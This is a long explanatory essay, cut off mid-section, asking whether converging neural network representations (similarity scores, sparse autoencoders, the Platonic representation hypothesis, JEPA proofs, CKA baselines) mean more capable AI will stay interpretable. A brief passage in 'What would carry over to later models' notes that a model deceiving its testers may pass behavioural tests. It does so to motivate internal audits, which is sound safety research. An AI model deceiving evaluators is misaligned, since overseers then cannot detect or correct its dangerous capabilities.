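# Do Converging Neural Network Representations Show That Stronger AI Models Will Stay Readable?

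## The argument from convergence to readability

An artificial neural network computes its outputs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by correcting the network's errors on a large body of data. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not choose, and mostly do not know, what the network learns from them. Interpretability researchers study networks' internal workings to find out. They have found that networks trained separately, sometimes on different kinds of data, often come to represent things in similar ways. Some of these shared representations correspond to things people recognize, such as the parts of image models that respond to curves, wheels or the heads of dogs.

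Some researchers reason that if today's models share concepts that people can name, a much more capable model will share them too. On this view, a system that outperforms people at most intellectual work would still have some internal marker for a dog and, more importantly, for a lie or a threat, and a person with the right tools could find it.

### Vectors, features and circuits

Take two image models, A and B, which their makers trained separately, and show model A a photograph of a dog. The photograph enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, simple units that add up weighted inputs and put out one number, the neuron's activation. The list of all activations in a layer is a vector, an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. That vector is the model's representation of the photograph. (The word also covers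 the whole mapping from inputs to vectors.)

Suppose each layer has three neurons, though real layers have thousands. Model A represents a dog as (4, 3, 0), a wolf as (3, 4, 0) and a jellyfish as (0, 0, 5). The usual way to compare two of these representations is to treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96 for dog and wolf, and 0 for dog and jellyfish.

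Model B represents the dog as (3, 4, 0), the wolf as (4, 3, 0) and the jellyfish as (0, 0, 5). B's numbers for the dog are the same as A's for the wolf, but this match means nothing because the order of the neurons is an accident of training. The cosines between the animals are the same in both models, and researchers compare models in this way, by checking whether they place the same things near each other. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University describes the method as measuring "the similarity of similarities". A similarity score measures how closely two models agree in this respect, and convergence means that the score rises as another variable, usually the models' capability or size, increases.

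A similarity score compares whole representations without identifying what their parts stand for. To find that out, researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that a network encodes. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a neuron that responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces. They generated images that maximized the neuron's activation, checked which real photographs activated it, and proposed rendering a three-dimensional dog's head from many angles as a further test.

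They also traced how the network builds the detector. Over three layers, it runs two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later set of neurons responds to heads facing either way. Connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, as these do, are called a circuit. Olah and colleagues could read parts of this circuit directly from the weights. For example, they could see that a unit for a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side.

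Some neurons respond to unrelated features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. The network also has a clean car detector in one layer, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues proposed that this mixing saves space by letting a layer store more features than it has neurons, which they called superposition.

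Superposition can represent three features in two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours, and the arithmetic is the same for a dog, a car and a jellyfish. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 on a flat page, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. Projecting an activation vector onto the dog arrow measures how much "dog" it contains. A photograph of a dog alone gives 1 for dog and −½ for each of the others, and a common type of neuron sets negative values to zero, leaving only the dog reading. A photograph with both a dog and a car gives only ½ for each. Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at once. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more features, since the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

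The small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) store features in this way only under some conditions. It is less certain how far this result extends to large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, partly because neurons can mix unrelated features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

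If features are directions and not single neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Its training penalises both inaccurate rewriting and the use of many entries. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each entry and try to say what they have in common. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model this way. He guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Barez and colleagues warn, however, that many of the features SAEs extract may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

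Researchers can also fit one dictionary to several models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did so for image models and found a "dog face" entry that the models share, along with entries that are active mainly in some of them. The dog-face entry covers the face but leaves out the eyes, so anyone who labelled it "dog" would expect it to respond in places where it does not. Olah imagines a similar case, in which a neuron that looks like a golden retriever detector turns out to detect floppy, U-shaped ears on several breeds. A feature or circuit therefore counts as readable here only if a person with tools can say correctly what it stands for and predict when it will be active.

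### The four premises

With these terms the optimistic inference can take the form of four premises and a conclusion.

1. Separately trained models learn similar representations. This is false if a model's features depend mostly on accidents of its own training, so that a second run gives a different set.
2. Similarity grows with capability. This is false if the best models agree no more than middling ones do, or if the apparent growth comes from the way researchers score models of different sizes.
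3. What the models share is readable. This is false if the common part consists largely of features that nobody can describe correctly.
4. The causes of premises 1 to 3 persist in models beyond human level. This is false if those causes include something a later model may lack, such as training on text and pictures that people made.

The conclusion is that a model far more capable than people will still work with concepts people can read.

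Several well-known ideas supply parts of this argument. The universality claim of 2020, that the same features and circuits form in different networks, is a version of Premise 1. The Platonic representation hypothesis of 2024 adds Premise 2, and its explanation is that networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others, so very different minds will form the same concepts. If true, it would provide much of Premise 4.

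The argument depends most on premise 4, and evidence about present models bears on it only indirectly. Its relevance to future models depends on why present models agree. Models might agree about dogs because dogs really are a distinct kind of thing that any good learner will notice, or because of how their training data was labeled. InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. As Olah and colleagues point out, it is no surprise that such a network uses many neurons to represent dogs. A second network trained on ImageNet would do the same, and the agreement would reflect the labels at least as much as the animals. More generally, Quanta Magazine notes that when stronger models trained on the same data agree more, they may simply be better at picking up the quirks of that data. A future model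 that learned from experiments or from its own trial and error would be learning about the same world as today's models, but its data might not have the same quirks.

### Resemblance is not readability

The argument shifts between three claims that are easy to confuse: models resemble one another, models resemble people, and people can read models. Any of these can be true without the others, but all three seem to hold in favourite examples such as the dog's head, which is probably why the differences go unnoticed.

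Models may resemble one another and still be unreadable. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) write in *Xeno-Interpretability* that "convergence does not imply human interpretability". They treat whether people can understand a representation as a separate question from what geometric form it takes and how many models have it. Two separately trained systems could settle on the same internal distinction although no human concept describes it. A and B, for example, might both have a direction that is strongly active for some photographs and not for others, with no difference between the two groups that a person could name. That direction would count toward a similarity score just as the dog does.

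A model may also resemble people and still be unreadable. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a review posted under Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). People easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. A network could likewise contain an ordinary concept of a dog in a form that no current tool can extract.

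People can also sometimes read features they had not thought of. InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond where a picture has fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues had not expected these neurons and at first could not make sense of them. They later realized that the pattern helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. An unfamiliar feature is therefore weaker evidence of unreadability than it seems, and a model that represents the world in its own way might still be readable with patient study.

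Because of these gaps, a rising similarity score supports Premise 2 but not Premise 3. Definitions can hide the gap between the two premises. Barez and colleagues at one point use "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a concept people can interpret, which makes every shared feature readable by definition. The argument needs the wider sense, in which a feature is anything about the input that the network encodes, whether or not anyone can name it. Barez and colleagues allow for such cases when they define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not have a natural human description. They add that most research concentrates on concepts people readily understand and that the rest remain underexplored, so a long catalogue of readable features partly reflects where researchers have looked.

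### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, made the clearest early forecast of how readability would change with capability. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, with a graph that plots models' readability against their strength.

The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to read. A linear regression, for instance, is a short list of coefficients, each giving the effect of one input. The curve then dips because, on Olah's account, small neural networks lack the capacity to express the right concepts and rely on confused approximations instead. It climbs again as models grow stronger and can express the proper concepts. Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1 is easier to read than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. The climb continues to about human level, where concepts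 are crispest. After that the curve falls, as models move to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

The rising stretch supports the optimistic inference and has an explanation, since a network with enough room to represent the real concept of a dog doesn't have to rely on a jumble of fur textures and ear shapes. But this support ends at about human level, and the conclusion concerns models beyond it. Past the peak, models might still resemble one another but share crisp concepts that people do not have, so Premises 1 and 2 could stay true while Premise 3 failed. Hubinger concludes that interpretability should be useful up to and including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, though perhaps not very far past it.

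A commenter on Hubinger's post asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program stronger than any human player, would sit on the graph. Olah called any answer wild speculation, but supposed that the program must have abstractions human players lack, and hoped that people could grasp them with effort. Olah expected the abstractions along the graph's downward slope to be very useful to anyone who masters them, but to take more and more work to master. Hubinger suggested that readability may decline only for unaided humans, and that an overseer with AI assistance might keep up.

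A peak at "human level" is also imprecise, because a single model can be far beyond people in one domain and behind them in another. It may therefore sit on both sides of the peak, with alien concepts for Go and muddled ones for something else.

None of this is strong evidence. Hubinger warns at the start of the post that everything in it is an interpretation of Olah's views. Olah called the post "a pretty accurate description" of those views, but later played down the graph. In reply to *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post from December 2022, Olah explained that the graph came from a talk in about 2017 and expressed a vague intuition that might or might not be true. The observations behind it were informal and all came from image models. Among networks that recognise handwritten digits, one with no hidden layer is easy to understand and one with a single hidden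 layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks, the type suited to images, are perhaps slightly easier to understand, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

Olah also listed other explanations for the pattern. Weaker models may have overfitted by memorising peculiarities of an easy dataset, later models may for some reason have less superposition, or the trend may be specific to vision. The forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right. If strong models are readable because they have found the true concepts, there is some reason to expect the next model to be readable too. But if the cause was spare neurons or a harder dataset rather than capability, a stronger model with more features to represent could be less readable.

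Language models fit the curve badly. In an exchange quoted in the same post, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objected that the smallest language models, which have a single layer, are easier to read than large ones. Olah agreed that language differs from vision and suspected that superposition is the main reason.

### What would carry over to later models

Safety researchers care whether models stay readable because behavioural tests have limits. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but it cannot show that the ability is absent, and a model that deceives its testers may pass. Examining the model's internals offers a separate check. Hubinger describes the simplest use, which is to audit a model before release and, if it has learned the wrong thing, discard it and train another. The auditor can do this only if the model's representations are readable enough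 to recognise the wrong thing in them.

In 2025, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He expected reliable diagnosis of even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On that timeline, the models that most need reading would arrive before the tools to read them, and work on earlier models would help only to the extent that it carries over to later ones.

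Some interpretability work would carry over to new models even if convergence failed, because researchers can train a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model whatever features the old one had. But they would lose the labels on millions of features, the circuits traced by hand, and the knowledge of where to look for deception. These findings accumulate if features and circuits recur from model to model. If features and circuits mostly do not recur, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

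## The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the best-known version of Premises 1 and 2 in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training objective, data and modality (the kind of data, such as images or text). The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside. In the analogy, the networks are the prisoners, and photographs and sentences are the shadows that the world casts.

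The hypothesis is that good networks resemble one another and that they are converging on an endpoint, a representation of the joint distribution over events in the world (which events occur and how likely they are to occur together). The second claim matters for Premise 4 because a model beyond human level should be closer than today's models to an endpoint that the world fixes.

### Comparing kernels

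Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function f that assigns a vector to each input, and they describe it by its kernel, K(x, y) = f(x)·f(y). The dot is the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. For vectors of length 1, this equals the cosine of the angle between them, so the kernel records how close together a model places each pair of inputs. A similarity score then compares the kernels of two models. The models may have different numbers of neurons, and one may receive photographs while the other receives captions, as long as each photograph has a matching caption.

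The paper's main measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Each item has k nearest neighbours in each of the two models, and the score is the fraction of neighbours the two lists share, averaged over all items.

Suppose two models represent six items as arrows of length 1 on a flat page, so only the angle of each arrow matters. The calculation below uses k = 2.

| Item | Angle in A | Two nearest in A | Angle in B | Two nearest in B | Shared, divided by 2 |
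|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0° | wolf, cat | 50° | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | 10° | dog, cat | 30° | dog, jellyfish | 0.5 |
| Cat | 25° | wolf, dog | 62° | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Jellyfish | 60° | cat, wolf | 0° | wolf, dog | 0.5 |
| Car | 120° | bus, jellyfish | 100° | bus, cat | 0.5 |
| Bus | 135° | car, jellyfish | 110° | car, cat | 0.5 |

The last column adds up to 4, so the score is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random lists would score 0.4 on average here, because each picks two of only five other items. The score depends only on the lists, so moving the car and the bus 50 degrees further from the animals in model B would not change it, because the lists would stay the same.

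Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common alternative, uses every entry of both kernels, so that move would change its score. Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They argue that the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much, and the trend becomes clearer as k gets smaller. This is a reasonable defence, but it narrows the finding. Stronger models agree more about which things are close neighbours, but it is much less clear that they agree more about the overall layout.

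### Stitching one network to another

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) describe an older test in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They attached the first layers of one trained image network to the last layers of another, with a simple stitching layer between them. They trained only the stitching layer, which can do little more than recombine its inputs linearly. If the hybrid classifies images about as well as the intact second network, the first network's representation contains what the second network's last layers need, in a form that a simple map can translate.

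The second network in their test was AlexNet, which gets 43% of ImageNet pictures wrong on its own. Without a stitching layer, the hybrids got over 99% wrong, because the neurons of separate networks are not in the same order. With a stitching layer, the first layer of a network trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, could replace AlexNet's first layer without raising the error. Replacing the first five layers raised the error to 65%, compared with 50% when the replacement came from a network trained on ImageNet. Shared training data therefore mattered most in the deeper layers, where one would expect to find concepts like dogs.

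Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used the method in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* to test what they called the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks are alike. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, replacing one's early layers with the other's added at most about 3 percentage points of error. The increase was about 5 points when one network had been trained with labels and the other without. Early layers from a network with more training data, more training time or wider layers improved a weaker network. This directly supports Premise 2, because it suggests that the stronger network had learned a better version of what the weaker one was already using.

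Later work makes stitching results harder to interpret. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small networks a stitch can succeed even when the borrowed layers end much deeper in their own network than the layers they replace. They suspect that the stitching layer finds some other representation that happens to work. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched models for entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers, and did the same with clustered random noise. A successful stitch shows that the later layers can get the right answer from what they receive, but the two networks may still represent very different things.

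### The 2024 experiments

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs from the Places-365 dataset, with k = 10. They measured competence by how well each model's representation transferred to 19 other classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and averaged the similarity scores within each group. The models that solved the most tasks clustered tightly, while the weak ones varied widely.

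This fits Premise 2, but the choice of models makes it hard to tell why. Seventeen were vision transformers, a type of large image network, trained with well-known methods such as ImageNet classification. Sixty were smaller networks trained on nearly as many datasets, many made of synthetic images, and one had no training. The weak models' representations may differ because the models were trained on very different images, and the strong models' representations may be similar partly because their training images were similar.

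Agreement between vision models and language models is better evidence, as Quanta Magazine explains, because they learned from entirely different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the pictures' captions to 11 language models. They measured similarity again with k = 10, using the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of models. A language model's similarity to the vision models rose roughly linearly with its ability to predict ordinary web text. Better vision models also matched language models more closely. Language models that were more similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

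The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two of a caption's ten nearest neighbours were also among its picture's ten nearest neighbours. Random lists would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a sign of major differences. The score also depends on the size of the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the cross-modal score falls about 50-fold on larger image sets when only the nearest neighbour counts, while scores between models of the same modality fall at most twofold.

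Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four MIT researchers, objected to the choice of data. He told Quanta that the Wikipedia pictures and their text contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what we encounter in the world is hard to translate from one form to another. Training may also affect how closely models match, apart from their capability. CLIP, an image model trained with captions, matched the language models more closely than the other vision models did, but the match weakened after CLIP was further trained to sort ImageNet pictures into categories.

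### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why larger and more general models would converge. The first is that a model with more tasks has fewer ways to succeed at all of them. A network that only has to separate dogs from jellyfish doesn't need to represent the shape of the ears, but one that also has to separate dogs from wolves probably does. This argument is sound, but a smaller set of solutions may still contain many different ones. Tasks constrain a network's outputs, and *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) notes that networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations.

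For example, multiplying one neuron's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. But it moves the dog from (4, 3, 0) to (40, 3, 0) and the wolf from (3, 4, 0) to (30, 4, 0), which raises the cosine between them from 0.96 to about 0.998. The tasks the models have in common also matter. Huh and colleagues expect tasks grounded in reality to favour a model of reality, but they exempt special-purpose systems and acknowledge that researchers tend to prefer human-like ones.

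The second cause is capacity. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, while two small networks may learn different approximations. This argument resembles Olah's explanation of why readability might improve between small and medium-sized models. However, it assumes that one best representation exists and that different training objectives share it. A larger network can also express more functions that fit the data equally well, so capacity alone might produce more variety.

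The third proposed cause, simplicity bias, is supposed to solve that problem. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, partly because engineers penalise large weights and partly because of how training works. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that this tendency gets stronger with size, so that large networks would all reach the same simple solution. But what counts as simple depends on the architecture and the training procedure. Two networks of the same design may agree because they share a bias that a network of a new design may not have. The simplest fit to human text would also include regularities that come from the writers rather than from what they wrote about.

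These arguments make Premise 2 plausible for large general models with similar designs and broadly similar tasks. They support Premise 4 less strongly, because a later model could differ in both design and tasks.

### Why an idealised learner recovers the statistics of events

Huh and colleagues also suggest what the representations may be converging toward. Their five-step argument is about contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell pairs of inputs that occurred close together from pairs that did not.

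1. The world is a series of discrete events. A camera or a writer turns each event into an observation, and the match is one-to-one, so that different events always produce different observations.
2. Training uses two kinds of pairs. Positive pairs are observations from nearby moments, and the pair (a, b) comes up with probability P(a, b). Negative pairs are independent draws, so the same pair comes up with probability P(a)P(b).
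3. The network scores each pair by the inner product f(a)·f(b), and training adjusts f so that the score separates positives from negatives. The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive. By Bayes' rule, this equals log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] plus a constant.
4. That logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. If dogs have probability 0.1, leashes 0.05 and the pair 0.02, the two occur together four times as often as chance would predict, and their PMI is ln 4, or about 1.39. The network's kernel is therefore a table of PMI values, shifted by a constant.
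5. Because observations match events one-to-one, two photographs occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do two sentences. A network trained on photographs and a network trained on sentences therefore learn the same kernel, which is the PMI of the events themselves.

Step 3 needs a condition, because not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that the PMI table can be one if the world is "smooth" enough. Their proof assumes that no two different events occur together more often than chance, which would rule out pairs like the dog and the leash. They call the condition somewhat strict and expect that it can be relaxed, partly because models could converge without matching the table exactly.

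Step 5 is a bigger problem, because it fails when observations lose information. Suppose red balls, blue balls and fire engines each make up a tenth of all events. Red balls occur near fire engines three times as often as chance, and blue balls as often as chance. For a network trained on colour photographs, the PMI with a fire engine is ln 3 (about 1.10) for a red ball and 0 for a blue one. A network trained on captions that say only "ball" has one item in place of two, and it occurs near fire engines twice as often as chance, with a PMI of ln 2 (about 0.69). The two kernels will never match, however large the networks are, because the captions leave out the balls' colour.

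Huh and colleagues accept this limit. Their examples are the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, which language may not capture, and a belief in freedom of speech, which is hard to show in an image. They suggest that the amount of information the two kinds of data share limits how similar the representations can become. In a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and the longer descriptions gave higher similarity scores.

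### The colour study

Huh and colleagues checked the PMI argument on colours. For images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, each pair at most four pixels apart in a small photograph, and calculated the PMI of each pair of colours from how often they occurred together. For text, they put 20 colour words into short sentences such as "This color is red", ran these through two language models, and measured the distances between the resulting vectors. They then arranged the colours in three dimensions to match each set of distances, and rotated and scaled the arrangements to fit CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences to people. The arrangements from images and text both roughly matched CIELAB. They also cite earlier work in which the match between text and human perception improved as language models got larger.

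Text alone is enough to place colours roughly as people see them, which is impressive. But the image side of this study is a table of counts, not a vision network. The study therefore supports the idea that pictures and text contain similar statistics about colour, but it is only indirect evidence that trained networks converge. Colour is also a favourable case because it has few dimensions and people have common words for it.

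### A theorem about training pairs

The 2024 derivation does not show how to make real models converge, other than by scaling them up. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a related theorem that suggests another way. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from positive pairs, which are inputs that the designers treat as two views of the same thing. Training pulls together the vectors that the network gives the two inputs, while a second term in the objective stops it from giving every input the same vector. In the version with the fullest proof, this term requires each of the vector's k numbers to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the data, and to be uncorrelated with the others.

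The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, each with its own photograph and its own caption. One JEPA trains on pairs of photographs and another on pairs of captions, and the pairs link the same states in both cases. The training objective depends only on which states are paired and which vectors they get, so the two networks are solving the same problem. If all the best solutions to that problem are rotations of one another, the two trained networks must agree up to a rotation. A rotation leaves every inner product unchanged, so their kernels are identical.

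This result depends on the solutions being unique up to rotation. A JEPA with k output numbers keeps the k properties of the world that change least between the two members of a pair. A spectral gap, meaning that the k-th most stable property is strictly more stable than the next, fully determines which properties the network keeps. If the two tie, two networks may keep different properties. Balestriero and LeCun also prove a limit on the disagreement when the two sets of pairs link somewhat different states. The limit grows with the difference between the sets and shrinks as the gap widens.

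Ties are a serious problem. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, considers pairs that always show exactly the same state, as two captions of one photograph might. Every property is then perfectly stable, so they all tie and there is no gap. With three equally likely states and a single output number, one network could give the dog 1.22, the wolf −1.22 and the jellyfish 0, while another gives the dog and the wolf 0.71 each and the jellyfish −1.41. Both networks meet the requirements on mean and variance and give identical numbers to the two members of every pair, so both are optimal. Yet the first separates dogs from wolves and the second separates mammals from jellyfish. In one dimension the only "rotation" is a change of sign, which does not turn one into the other.

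If some pairs joined a dog with a wolf, the first network would no longer be optimal and both networks would learn the second solution. So the theorem can still apply when pairs link different but related states. Li also objects that real captions leave things out, which breaks the one-to-one assumption, as it does in the 2024 derivation. Balestriero and LeCun say that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

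The experiments are still informative because they vary the pairs and hold other things fixed. Balestriero and LeCun distinguish good views, such as two people's captions of one photograph, from bad views, such as two excerpts from a single caption. The excerpts share the caption's wording as well as its subject, so a network may use some of its k numbers to represent wording, and no image model could match those numbers. Balestriero and LeCun also show that next-token prediction, the usual training objective for language models, has the form of a JEPA with bad views, because it pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation. They suggest that this is why language models match vision models only partly, but they describe this step as heuristic.

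They trained the same small text network in three ways on captions of 29,000 photographs from Flickr, and compared each version with a separately trained image network. The mutual nearest-neighbour score was 0.062 with good views, 0.047 with bad views and 0.042 with next-token prediction. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph in one sequence raised its score only to 0.043, so pairing the captions in the data was not enough to match the score from good views.

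They then trained a 109-million-parameter network on texts from 940 million web images and scored it against DINOv2 on the Wikipedia test that Huh and colleagues used.

| Text model | Parameters | Score against DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA, bad views, same texts | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
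| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |

The good-view figure is an average of three training runs, and a fourth run with a different setting reached only 0.121. With good views, the network scored about as high after 21.6 million training samples as it did with next-token prediction after 900 million. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that "positive views, and not scale alone" are the way to get shared representations. Li disputes that the theorem explains these results but accepts them as evidence that the quality of the pairs affects similarity.

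### Similarity without capability

For Premise 2, the most important comparison in that table is between the first row and the last two, because it shows that similarity does not require general capability. The small network cannot write text, yet its representations are more similar to DINOv2's than those of language models with more than 600 times as many parameters.

High similarity can even go with worse performance. In *Good Views Are Not Enough*, Xu (2026) built an artificial task in which the next token depends on both the scene and a detail that good views teach a network to ignore. The JEPA represented the scene almost perfectly (an error of 0.004) and more accurately than a network trained on next-token prediction. But its prediction loss was 0.67 nats per token, compared with 0.39 for the next-token network, which was close to the lowest loss achievable. When the detail had no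 effect on the next token, the JEPA predicted slightly better. Xu also proved that good views do not guarantee a shared solution under the kind of objective Balestriero and LeCun used in their experiments, which pushes the vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution. In some small artificial worlds, every optimal network keeps irrelevant details because they improve the fit to that distribution.

Scale still increases similarity when the training method stays the same. A good-view text network's score on the Wikipedia test rose from 0.034 with Flickr captions to 0.125 with texts from 50 million web images, and the 2024 experiments showed a similar trend among ordinary language models. Premise 2, that similarity grows with capability, is therefore more plausible when restricted to models whose training treats the same things as alike. A later model that learned mainly from its own experiments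 might be far more capable and still fall outside that group.

Training can also treat inputs as alike for reasons other than the structure of the world. Balestriero and LeCun trained image networks on video clips, pairing either different frames of a clip or different crops of one frame. The network trained on frames matched text better. But DINOv2, which learned from crops, was more similar to the network trained on crops (0.144) than to the one trained on frames (0.132), so in this case similarity followed a shared training method.

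Good views keep only what separate observations have in common, but someone has to know which observations belong together, so the result may still depend on the training method. For the web images, an image-captioning model wrote two of the three texts for each picture, and replacing those two with a paraphrase of the original text lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. Two captions of a photograph also share only what their writers chose to mention. Networks trained on such pairs could therefore agree perfectly while sharing only the parts of the world that people put into words.

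## How much convergence survives stricter tests

Most of the evidence for Premises 1 and 2 consists of similarity scores, which can rise for reasons unrelated to what the models learned. Maria Brbić, who heads a machine-learning laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL, says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that even two untrained networks with random weights can score above zero. If that baseline grows with network size, larger models will seem to converge even when they have no more in common than smaller ones.

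### Centred kernel alignment

The problem is easiest to see in CKA, the measure that Huh and colleagues tried first. It compares two models' kernels in four steps.

1. Subtract each model's average vector from all of its vectors, so that the data are centred on zero.
2. For each model, make a table of the inner products between every pair of inputs.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results.
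4. Divide by the product of the tables' sizes, where a table's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. It is 1 for models A and B in the dog, wolf and jellyfish example, because their tables are identical. It is 0 for the two optimal but incompatible networks in Li's counterexample. Rotating all of a model's vectors, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change CKA.

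There is an equivalent formula that uses neurons instead of pairs of inputs. Let X and Y be the two models' centred activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a table as in step 4. The table XᵀY has one entry for every pairing of a neuron in one model with a neuron in the other, and the entry measures how strongly the two vary together across the inputs.

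### Chance similarity in wide and deep models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA rises with the models' width, meaning the number of neurons in a layer. Two unrelated neurons do not vary together on average, but on any limited set of inputs they will happen to do so slightly. CKA squares these accidents, so they add up instead of cancelling out. For two independent representations with d_x and d_y neurons and n inputs, the squared covariances add up to d_x d_y/(n − 1) on average. (The proof assumes that each neuron has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others in its own model.)

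CKA can give unrelated models a high similarity score when they have many neurons relative to the number of inputs. Suppose two such models have 1,024 neurons each and are compared on 1,024 inputs. The expected sum of squared correlations between their neurons is 1,024²/1,023, or about 1,025. If the activations are random draws from a bell curve, the denominator of CKA on the same scale is about 2,050, so the models score about 0.5. With 4,096 neurons each, the sum is about 16,400 and the denominator about 20,500, so the score rises to about 0.8, although these models are also unrelated. Using 100,000 inputs would lower that score to about 0.04, but the comparisons of vision and language models used about a thousand.

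Width also inflates similarity scores when models do share a signal. For a simple kind of shared signal, Gröger and colleagues prove that CKA approaches 1 as the models get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed, however weak the signal is.

Depth adds a second error. Researchers do not know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Two ten-layer models give 100 comparisons. If the scores of unrelated layers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 100 will average about 0.15. Models with 25 and 40 layers give 1,000 comparisons, which raises that average to about 0.165. The real effect is probably smaller, because adjacent layers resemble each other, so the comparisons are not independent. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so both errors inflate the scores of large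 models most.

The nearest-neighbour score has a much lower baseline. When two models are unrelated, each item on one model's list of neighbours has a k/(n − 1) chance of appearing on the other's, whatever the models' widths. The baseline is 10/1,023, or 0.0098, for the 2024 comparison of pictures and captions, and almost the same for the comparison among vision models.

Huh and colleagues used the highest score among many pairs of layers, but this makes little difference here. If the neighbour lists vary independently from item to item, the chance score for one pair of layers has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so the best of 1,000 pairs would average about 0.013. The highest score between a vision model and a language model, 0.16, is low but about twelve times that chance average, and the size of the models does not explain it.

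### Removing the baseline by shuffling

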